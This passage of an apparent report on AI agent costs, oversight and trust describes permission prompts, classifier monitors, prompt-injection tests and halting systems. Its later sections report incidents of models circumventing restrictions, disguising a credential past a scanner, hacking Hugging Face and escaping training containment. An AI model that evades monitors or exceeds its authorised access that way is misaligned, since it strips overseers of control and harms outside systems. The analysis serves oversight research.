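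Part of the cost of switching models comes from caching, because a new model can't use the old one's cache. Kumar and Pandey point out that the cheaper model's price for new text should therefore be compared with the expensive model's price for cached text. At Park and colleagues' prices, Opus 5.5 rereads 100,000 tokens for 2.2 cents. Sonnet 5.5 charges half as much as Opus for new input, but reading the same history for the first time would cost 22 cents, so switching to it for a single step would cost far more than staying with Opus.

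A harness can avoid this by giving the cheap model only a small piece of the work, such as a long log to summarise. But in Kumar and Pandey's calculations, cutting off long tool results saved as much as having a cheap model summarise them. They didn't measure how much useful information either method would lose.

### Agents that wake up to check for work

Some agents run in the background and wake at regular intervals. The personal agents described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) wake every 30 minutes by default, read a checklist and message the user only if something needs attention. At that rate, the user pays for 48 model calls a day even if the agent sends no messages.

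If each call includes 100,000 tokens of history and the cache expires between calls, Opus 5.5 costs 55 cents per wake-up, or about $26 a day. A fresh session with 10,000 tokens would cost about $2.60 a day. An ordinary program can reduce the cost further by checking whether there is anything to do before it calls the model. In a configuration quoted in *CONTRA* (2026), the harness makes no call when the checklist is empty. This misses nothing if the checklist is complete, but the agent won't notice a problem that nobody put on the list.

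*Good to Go* (2026) reports that for tasks that recur in the same form, recording the agent's actions once and replaying them uses 99% fewer tokens and succeeds 99% of the time. Replaying involves no judgment, so it suits producing a weekly report better than finding the cause of a new fault.

### Paying for agents in an organisation

Fixed subscriptions work for chatbots because a typical person uses a limited number of tokens. Agents' costs vary too much for that, and Bai and colleagues expect usage-based pricing to remain the most practical option. The customer then pays for failed runs as well as successful ones.

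Costs are hard to budget because they vary even between runs of the same task. The most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Expert estimates of how long a person would need also predicted token use poorly. Nearly 7% of the tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task estimated to take over an hour.

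When Bai and colleagues asked agents to estimate their own token use before starting, the correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and every model guessed too low. Records of similar jobs are probably a better basis for a budget. A team's budget can absorb some variation because it covers many runs, but the cap on a single run has to allow for a successful run that uses an unusually large number of tokens.

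Total spending can rise even as tasks get cheaper. The best models with fewer than 40 billion parameters went from solving almost none of SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to 61.2% in early 2026, according to Zhou and colleagues, so a lot of routine work no longer needs a large model. But if the price per task halves and people run eight times as many tasks, the bill quadruples. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use quadrupled between August and October, to $2,400 at list prices.

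A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low price per task. In Ganz and colleagues' tests, Haiku needed 80 steps where Opus needed 31, and cost more than half as much as Opus.

### Agent costs and wages

If a person's time costs $100 an hour, the $45 run costs as much as 27 minutes of their work. An hour spent reviewing the result would cost more than two runs. For jobs that take a person several hours, making review easier may therefore save more money than making tokens cheaper.

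Failed attempts can still make a long job too expensive. Suppose the hazard rate is constant, and nobody checks the work until the end. A job of *t* hours then needs 2^(*t*/*T*50) attempts on average, where *T*50 is the agent's 50% time horizon. If the agent costs *a* for each hour of human work it attempts, and the wage is *w*, the agent is cheaper as long as

*t* < *T*50 × log₂(*w*/*a*)

If *a* is $4 and *w* is $100, the limit is about 4.6 time horizons. That is about 186 hours for an agent with a 40-hour horizon, but about ten hours for one with the 2.2-hour horizon implied by OpenAI's October results. Halving the agent's price adds one time horizon to the limit, while doubling the horizon doubles the limit. The formula leaves out review and assumes that attempts are independent, so the real limits are probably lower.

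The 200-hour job described earlier would take an average of 6,400 hours of agent work without checks during the run, but about 240 hours with reliable regular checks. Money spent on checks can therefore extend a run much further than the same money spent on whole new attempts.

### When more spending stops helping

The evidence on whether larger budgets help seems contradictory. In Bai and colleagues' study, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run of a task to the second cheapest and then levelled off. But Lamb and colleagues found that greater spending generally went with more successes.

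Lamb and colleagues varied the budget they gave the agent, while Bai and colleagues compared runs whose cost depended on how each run went. A run that goes wrong early often becomes expensive because the agent keeps trying to recover, so the failure may cause the high cost. Bai and colleagues' comparison therefore doesn't show that the same agent would do worse with a larger budget.

In its most expensive runs, agents unproductively opened and edited the same files again and again. A harness can count these repeats without calling a model and use the count to decide when to stop the run or ask for help.

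## How trust is extended to agents over time

A principal who trusts an agent can review less of its work and leave it alone for longer. Some of that trust is habit, because people stop looking closely after hundreds of approvals in which nothing goes wrong. Trust can also rest on evidence from checked work that justifies giving the agent a wider remit. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because the principal steps in less often in both cases.

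### How supervision changes with experience

Much of the data on these habits comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of people using the coding agent Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before running commands or changing files, unless the user chose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

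Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals, since someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting, or had harder work to do, from the start.

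Claude's median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Their length rose steadily across model releases, so better models can't fully explain the increase. Users were probably also becoming more willing to let Claude work uninterrupted and giving it more ambitious tasks. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled, perhaps because new users were more cautious.

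Claude also limited its own runs by stopping to ask questions. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 11% were to get approval before acting. But an agent can only ask about a gap it notices, and Huang and colleagues' agents asked about missing constraints in about 4% of runs. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

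Anthropic staff had some reason to intervene less in Claude Code's work. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The rise in success rate is less certain than the fall in interventions, because Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

### What approval prompts catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99.9% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they do push back on some things, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a permission prompt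 does.

An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

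The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone protecting a real customer database. Those lower stakes can't easily explain why they became less careful during a session. Part of the decline could have another cause, though, if the testers who saw the most prompts also clicked through them fastest.

Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

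### Automatic approval

Anthropic's auto mode uses a second model to decide whether an agent's actions can proceed. Routine actions, such as reading files or editing code inside the project, go ahead without a check. For the rest, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide whether to approve the agent's actions.

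The first three rows of the table come from the earlier post and the last two from the August one. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed the attacks in the last row.

| What the classifier judged | Errors |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Let 17% through |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Let 5.7% through |
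| The 1,053 dangerous commands shown to the testers | Let 11% through |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after Anthropic improved the classifier | Let 7% through |

The 52 real actions are the most relevant to ordinary work, but the sample is so small that the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

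Anthropic accepted some of these misses to avoid interruptions. The classifier's fast first stage alone would miss 6.6% of the 52 actions, but it would block 8.5% of harmless ones, or 17 in a run of 200. A slower second stage rechecks the actions that the first stage flags. This reduces false blocks to about one in 200 actions, but lets more of the dangerous actions through.

Having a person approve actions in addition to the classifier would have added little in the experiment. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the two together would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because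 users who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. The length of an unattended run can therefore depend largely on who approves the actions, even with the same model.

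### What a clean record proves

A principal who wants evidence has to count cases that somebody checked. As with random test inputs, the chance that *n* independent cases all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the share of cases in which the agent fails. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*. For small *p* the answer is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, and since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3,

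*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The statistical rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate when no failures have been seen. With 95% confidence, the rate is below about 3% after 100 cases without a failure and below 0.6% after 500. The true rate may be much lower. A single failure in 500 cases raises the limit to about 0.95%.

A pilot in Utah reduces human review in steps of this size. Since October, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The last column of the table below assumes that the physicians find no failures.

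| Patients | What a physician does | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before the AI issues it | 3% by the end |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | 0.6% by the end |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Falls slowly as the sample grows |

After 100 clean cases, as many as 12 of the next 400 patients could still get a wrong prescription before a physician reviewed it. After 500, as many as six of the next 1,000 could, and the physician might never see most of those cases. This risk may be acceptable here because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The same record would be a poor basis for letting the AI prescribe a drug that can kill.

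The weekly sample detects a large change more reliably than a small one. Suppose the physician checks 20 cases a week and the failure rate jumps to 5%. The first week's sample has a 64% chance of containing a failure, and four weeks of samples have a 98% chance. If the rate rises only to 1%, four weeks of samples have a 55% chance of containing a failure.

A clean record also depends on the reviewers noticing failures. If they miss a share *m* of them, the limit becomes

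3 / (*n*(1 − *m*))

If reviewers missed as many failures as Anthropic's testers did, 500 apparently clean cases would show only that the failure rate was below 4.4%. Physicians presumably miss far fewer, but the formula shows how approving out of habit undermines the evidence, since people who approve without looking produce a clean record whatever the agent does.

Repeated tests can make an agent's record look longer than it is. Trajectory Labs tested Claude models in auto mode against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be 0.4% at 95% confidence. But in METR's tests, repeated runs of the same task usually all passed or all failed. If the same is true of these attacks, there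 are only 72 independent cases, and the upper limit is about 4%.

Long jobs provide evidence of an agent's reliability slowly. An agent that does one week-long job at a time completes about 50 a year, so a year without failures would still leave an upper limit of 6% on its estimated failure rate. Lowering that limit to 0.6% would take about ten years without a failure. A principal can gather evidence faster by running many jobs in parallel or counting shorter tasks, but success at short tasks is weak evidence about long ones.

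### When the record stops applying

By the time an agent has built up a good record, its developer may have replaced the model. The record is then weaker evidence about the new agent, even if the new agent is better on average. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem with an internal model built to work for very long periods. The new model often kept trying when it met a restriction in its test environment, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

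In one case, a user had told an OpenAI model to post its results only to an internal channel, while the benchmark's own instructions said to post them publicly. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restriction on outside access, then published the results. Earlier models had given up on that step. Their clean record was partly due to a lack of persistence, which OpenAI had set out to change.

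A principal can run a new model on old cases and compare its output with the results that people approved earlier. This takes little effort, but it can't show how the model will behave in situations its predecessor never reached.

An agent's record also becomes weaker evidence when its tasks change. Suppose an agent has handled 500 cases without a failure, of which only 25 were hard. The upper limit on its failure rate is 0.6% overall but about 12% for hard cases. If the principal then sends it mostly hard cases, the 12% limit applies. Restricting an agent to a narrow set of tasks, as Utah does, keeps its record relevant for longer.

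A few hundred clean cases prove almost nothing about rare but severe failures. If an agent causes a disaster in one case in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that 500 cases will contain none. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports on a search for models that had reached the open internet during tests. If ten of the 481 million transcripts contained an incident, a random sample of a million would have only a 2% chance of including one.

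An agent's behaviour may also depend on whether it believes the situation is real. If it can tell that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would in ordinary work, which would make its record too favourable. It may also behave worse if it thinks its actions have no real effects. In the incidents that Anthropic's search found, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. The models also ran without the safeguards that released products have. Some attacked real systems, which shows how dangerous a wrong belief about the environment can be, but doesn't show that the models would have done the same if they had known the systems were real. Unannounced checks of real work avoid both problems as long as the agent can't tell which cases will be checked.

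### How companies withdrew trust in 2026

OpenAI paused access to the long-running model after several such failures. In another case, the model disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner, and openly said so. Because each step could look acceptable by itself, the company built a monitor that reviews a run as a whole and can pause it. OpenAI also turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs.

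When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the misses to be low severity. It then restored limited access and, by 20 July, several weeks later, had observed no serious circumvention. This is a sensible way to rebuild trust, but tests based on known failures can't rule out new kinds of failure.

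That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't learn of the break-in until a week later. Until then, the agents' record would have looked clean.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the response in August. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold. It now aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated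 that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computation used by the monitored models. At that rate, monitoring the $45 run described earlier would cost about $9.

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the restrictions around its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October, and decided to start a new training run instead of resuming that model's.

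OpenAI has since changed its containment and its means of stopping a run. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that frontier training now takes place offline. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and they found new ways out. OpenAI now has a chance to close these before another model uses them unexpectedly.

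OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system fails, which guards against a repeat of September's failure. A 35-second halt would have ended the September run within about 19 minutes of the problem starting, instead of nearly three hours, if someone had decided to halt it as soon as they acknowledged the alert. An agent that acts every ten seconds could still take more than 100 actions in those 19 minutes. Most of the delay now comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do, and a faster halt can't help with a breach that nobody notices for a week.

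In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. The ideal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI admits that it can't yet make one as rigorous for AI.

Anthropic, where Claude led about a quarter of AI research and development work in August, withdrew trust too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous roles. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier for tests. If a model tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

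In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on real websites, both in tests and in internal use. Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This protects outsiders but makes the evaluations less informative about how Claude behaves on live websites.

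Many of these incidents involved unfinished models or tests without the usual safeguards, so they don't give a failure rate for the agents customers use. OpenAI's test of whether agents stay within their authorised scope is more encouraging. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, because even in a test of only ten cases, an agent that exceeded its scope 48% of the time would have about a 1 in 700 chance of staying within it every time.

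A clean result in 100 cases does not settle how much freedom to give an agent, because its failure rate could still be 3%. At that rate, an agent that faced 100 similar choices a week would exceed its authority at least once in 95% of weeks.

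## How much of the limit lies in the model

Automatic approval, clearer instructions and better checks can all improve what an agent achieves with an unchanged model. These gains support the claim that management limits agents more than ability does, but they don't prove it, because a more able model might not have needed the help. Testing the claim requires experiments that vary the harness and the model separately, keeping the other fixed each time.

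### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose two models attempt the same tasks in two harnesses, with these success rates.

| | Plain harness | Improved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 50% |
| Newer model | 60% | 65% |

The improved harness raises the older model's score by 30 points but the newer model's by only five. The newer model scores 40 points higher than the older one in the plain harness and 15 points higher in the improved one. Changing both adds 45 points, of which the model accounts for 15 or 40, depending on which change comes first. Working out how far one improvement replaces the other requires the scores of both models in both harnesses.

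Published results often leave out some of the numbers needed to separate the model's effect from the setup's. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. The adapted setup added almost 30 points. But leading models had scored under 1% when the test came out in March, so newer models account for most of the rise since then. The results don't show what the March models would have scored in the adapted setup.

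### The same model in different harnesses

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with many tools and automatic compaction, while mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line and stops when the context window is full. Liu and Han also repeated many runs under the same conditions, which earlier comparisons had rarely done, even though one agent's scores on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to six points across ten runs with the same setup.

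The table shows the share of 45 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks that four of the models solved, averaged over any repeated runs.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23% | 31% | 24% |
| HY4-Preview | 52% | 56% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52% | 46% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81% | 82% | 84% |

Each harness did best with some of the models, but the average differences between harnesses across all seven models were too small to distinguish from zero. Changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. One of the larger differences was on a bigger set of easier tasks, where Qwen3.8-27B lost eight to nine points in OpenCode, probably because OpenCode didn't continue replies that had reached the output length limit.

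The differences between models are much larger, at 50 to 60 points in each column, but they come from comparing a small open model with a far stronger one. Claude Opus 5 solved an average of 35.3 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, and its successor, Opus 5.5, solved 36.3. That gain is smaller than the gap between the best and worst harness in every row of the table. Whether the model or the harness seems to matter more therefore depends partly on how different the models are.

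Two other studies give a more balanced comparison. Liu and Han cite a benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam*, on which scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses running the same model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. Twelve scores usually span a wider range than five, by a factor of about 1.4 if both groups vary equally. After that correction, the models still differed about 2.4 times as much as the harnesses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks, and found that the model explained 2.7% of the variance in outcomes and the harness 0.3%. That is nine times the variance, so the typical difference between models was about three times as large as that between harnesses.

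In the same study, differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance, 12 times as much as differences between models, partly because the benchmark's tasks vary widely in difficulty. But a principal can choose which tasks to delegate, and that choice may matter more than the choice between models of similar strength.

More elaborate harnesses can also do harm. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) ran agents unattended on 58 chains of coding tasks and compared three other harnesses with mini-SWE-agent. None of them raised any model's success rate. Seven of the twelve comparisons were consistent with no difference, and five showed a loss. The largest loss was 29 points, for GLM-5.3-Flash in Codex. Another harness had no time limit on individual commands, and four chains each got stuck in a single command for more than two hours.

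Harnesses seem to affect cost more than success. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that success rates differed by at most eight percentage points between three harnesses, while tokens per solved task differed 40-fold. The 40-fold figure is probably too high, because the cheapest harness reported about 750 tokens a turn for one model, which seems too few to include the instructions and a growing history. Liu and Han priced every token at the supplier's list prices and found cost differences between harnesses ranging from under 10% for some models to three or four times for another.

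### Where the harness makes a large difference

The harness matters much more when the work doesn't fit in the context window. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited an agent to 20,480 tokens of context on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One version of the harness kept the full conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The same model solved 43 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. The changes also helped three other models without any adjustment.

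Most recent models have context windows many times that size, so they seldom fill them while working on a single bug. But a week-long job outgrows any window, so even a strong model may then face the same limit as Lewis's agents. The comparisons that found little difference between harnesses mostly used tasks too short to test this.

Changing the harness also leaves most of management the same, including the instruction, the tests and the number of attempts. When Huang and colleagues removed the goal from their instructions but kept the same models and harnesses, success fell by 63 points, which is more than the gap between the weakest and strongest models in most comparisons. The small effect of harnesses is therefore weak evidence that management as a whole matters little.

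### The same harness with newer models

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects SWE-bench results for several generations of models. With the SWE-agent harness and extra tools, success rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. With mini-SWE-agent, it rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Opus 4.5. Both gains are about 24 points, far more than most harness changes produce.

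The survey also suggests that newer models depend less on the harness. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 23.2% of the tasks in one harness and 38.8% in another. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%. Some narrowing is inevitable as scores approach 100%, but the difference between the models also appears in the odds of success, which the better harness multiplied by 2.1 for GPT-4o and by less than 1.3 for the Opus models.

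Some parts of a harness become unnecessary for the same reason. Liu and Han cite a study in which capable models did as well with only a command line as with a larger set of tools, at lower cost. In another study they cite, 35 consecutive releases of one harness brought no significant gain with a fixed model, while token use nearly doubled. The context resets that Anthropic added for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may also become unnecessary.

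Newer models may also need less careful instructions. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. If the instructions were still as vague, the better model made up for some of what they left out. Part of the gain may also have come from Anthropic's engineers learning to delegate, or from changes to Claude Code over the same period. These explanations apply less to a recurring internal test in which each new model tries to make the same training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, while Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

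### Sorting failures by cause

Another method is to examine the records of failed runs for what went wrong. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) set the pattern for these studies in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They examined 1,642 runs by seven multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. Problems with the system's design made up 44.2% of the failures, poor coordination between agents 32.3%, and missing or inadequate checks 23.5%.

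Such shares mean little unless different readers would put the same failure in the same category. Researchers usually measure this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Raters in Cemri and colleagues' study agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

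Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, applied the method to single agents on tasks of increasing length. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and sorted the failures into seven categories. Four of these are "process-level" failures, which arise during the run and made up 72.5% of the total. They are trouble with the environment, trouble with the instruction, bad plans, and early mistakes that later steps build on. The other 27.5% were "design-level" failures, in which the agent ran out of memory, ignored a constraint, or acted on a false assumption.

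Two experts who labelled the same 40 failed runs reached a kappa of 0.61. If they would have agreed on a quarter of the runs by chance, they disagreed on about 12 of the 40. An AI model labelled the full set, and it agreed with one human rater more closely (0.84) than the two experts agreed with each other. The model may have learned that rater's interpretation of the categories.

Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve the main problems, and recommend better planning, memory and checks during the run. But the shares can't be used to predict how stronger models would do. A stronger model might avoid bad plans, and the models in this study date from 2025.

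The result also depends on the categories used. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers reported on the code-hosting site GitHub, and 63% of them fell into types with no counterpart in Cemri and colleagues' list. People report failures on GitHub while building or maintaining a system, so that sample probably contains more broken connections and fewer bad decisions. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three raters with software backgrounds all picked the same step as the point of failure in 74% of cases, but their kappa for agreement on the main category was only 0.62.

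### Why one failure can count against both sides

Wang and colleagues' category for instructions shows the difficulty, because it includes both failures that the principal helped cause and failures to follow clear instructions. In one of their examples, an agent is asked to "show churned users" without being told what churn means. It assumes the term means users who haven't logged in for 30 days, but the organisation defines it differently. In another, a robot is clearly told to put a block in the bowl that doesn't match its colour, but puts it in the matching one.

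Even the churn example could be blamed on the model, because a more careful agent would have looked for the organisation's definition or asked for it. Forgotten constraints are just as ambiguous. Wang and colleagues treat a constraint that is still in the context but ignored as a design problem. A better memory system might repeat the constraint at the right moment, but a model that took its whole context into account wouldn't need the reminder.

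The harness can also change how a model fails. In Vats and Golev's tests, both models tended to stop when they got stuck if they were running in the harness Goose, to submit wrong solutions in OpenHands, and to run out of time in OpenCode. Someone who read only the OpenHands records might have concluded that the models were overconfident, but the same models seldom or never submitted wrong solutions in the other two harnesses.

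Teams of agents pose the same problem. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 failed runs in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds. Many failures arose after the agents first saw each other's answers, and sometimes the group suppressed a minority's correct answer. In those cases at least one agent could solve the problem, so a better way of reaching decisions could have saved the run. But giving up a right answer under pressure is also a weakness in the model.

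A clearer definition is based on what would have prevented the failure. A failure is due to the model if a better model would have succeeded under the same management, and due to management if the same model would have succeeded under better management. Many failures are then due to both. If a better brief would have prevented 60 of 100 failures and a stronger model 70, at least 30 are counted twice, and the shares add up to 130%.

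This definition also requires experiments, because a record of a run can't show what would have happened otherwise. Cemri and colleagues redesigned some systems without changing the model and gained up to 15.6%, which is direct evidence that the design caused part of the failure. Such an experiment also needs to rerun the original system for comparison, since some failed runs would succeed on a second attempt with nothing changed.

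### Anthropic's faster progress

If people's capacity to manage agents were the tightest limit, better models would do little to speed up a company's work. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside test of this in a real organisation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the assessment, for which a small team spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

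Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's researchers had not anticipated a substantial acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free tokens.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that matters most here. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

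In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to be for overall progress to double. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from ideas that get more out of each unit of computation. METR found that faster growth in training didn't explain the change, so ideas must have arrived more than twice as fast, or 2.5 to 3 times as fast if they supply between half and two thirds of normal progress. Finding ideas takes both labour and computer time for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up, labour must have increased by the square of the speed-up in ideas. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra estimates four to nine times as much labour, then raises this to perhaps ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a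 figure of about 12.

With a tenfold labour gain, at most a tenth of the researchers' original work could still proceed at the old speed, even if agents did the rest instantly. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the assumed speed-up in progress. If progress is 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, the same steps give a labour gain of about 2.6 to 3.2 before the final allowance, and people could still be doing about a third of the work at their old pace.

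Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI deserves less of the credit. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computer time for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. A rough version of the calculation is simple. If labour and research compute grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. How far this applies depends on how much Anthropic actually expanded its research compute. If Tadepalli is right, a larger budget for experiments explains part of what looks like the effect of better models.

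Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position between these. A doubling driven by labour shows that extra labour can have a substantial effect despite a shortage of compute, but compute may still become the limit later.

The assessment has a more basic weakness as evidence in the dispute over management, because Anthropic's models improved while its staff gained experience with them, and the faster pace reflects both. It does suggest that neither the models nor the way staff managed them had stopped progress by October 2026. It also measures progress on well-defined tasks, where results are easy to check and management should matter least.

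### The case for each position

The case for the harness is strongest for very long jobs. Nijkamp and colleagues, who ran the Salesforce campaign, attribute an agent's continuity to its files, clock and written rules, because no model's working memory lasts as long as the job. Even a more intelligent model would need some record of what it had done. Once a design for keeping files and waking an agent is public, though, others can copy it in weeks, and the quality of the agent's decisions may then become the limit again.

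Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a broader argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change, more than capability, will determine how fast it has effects. Arithmetic supports them wherever people keep part of the work. If people still do a share *h* of a process at the old speed and agents do the rest *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

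1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

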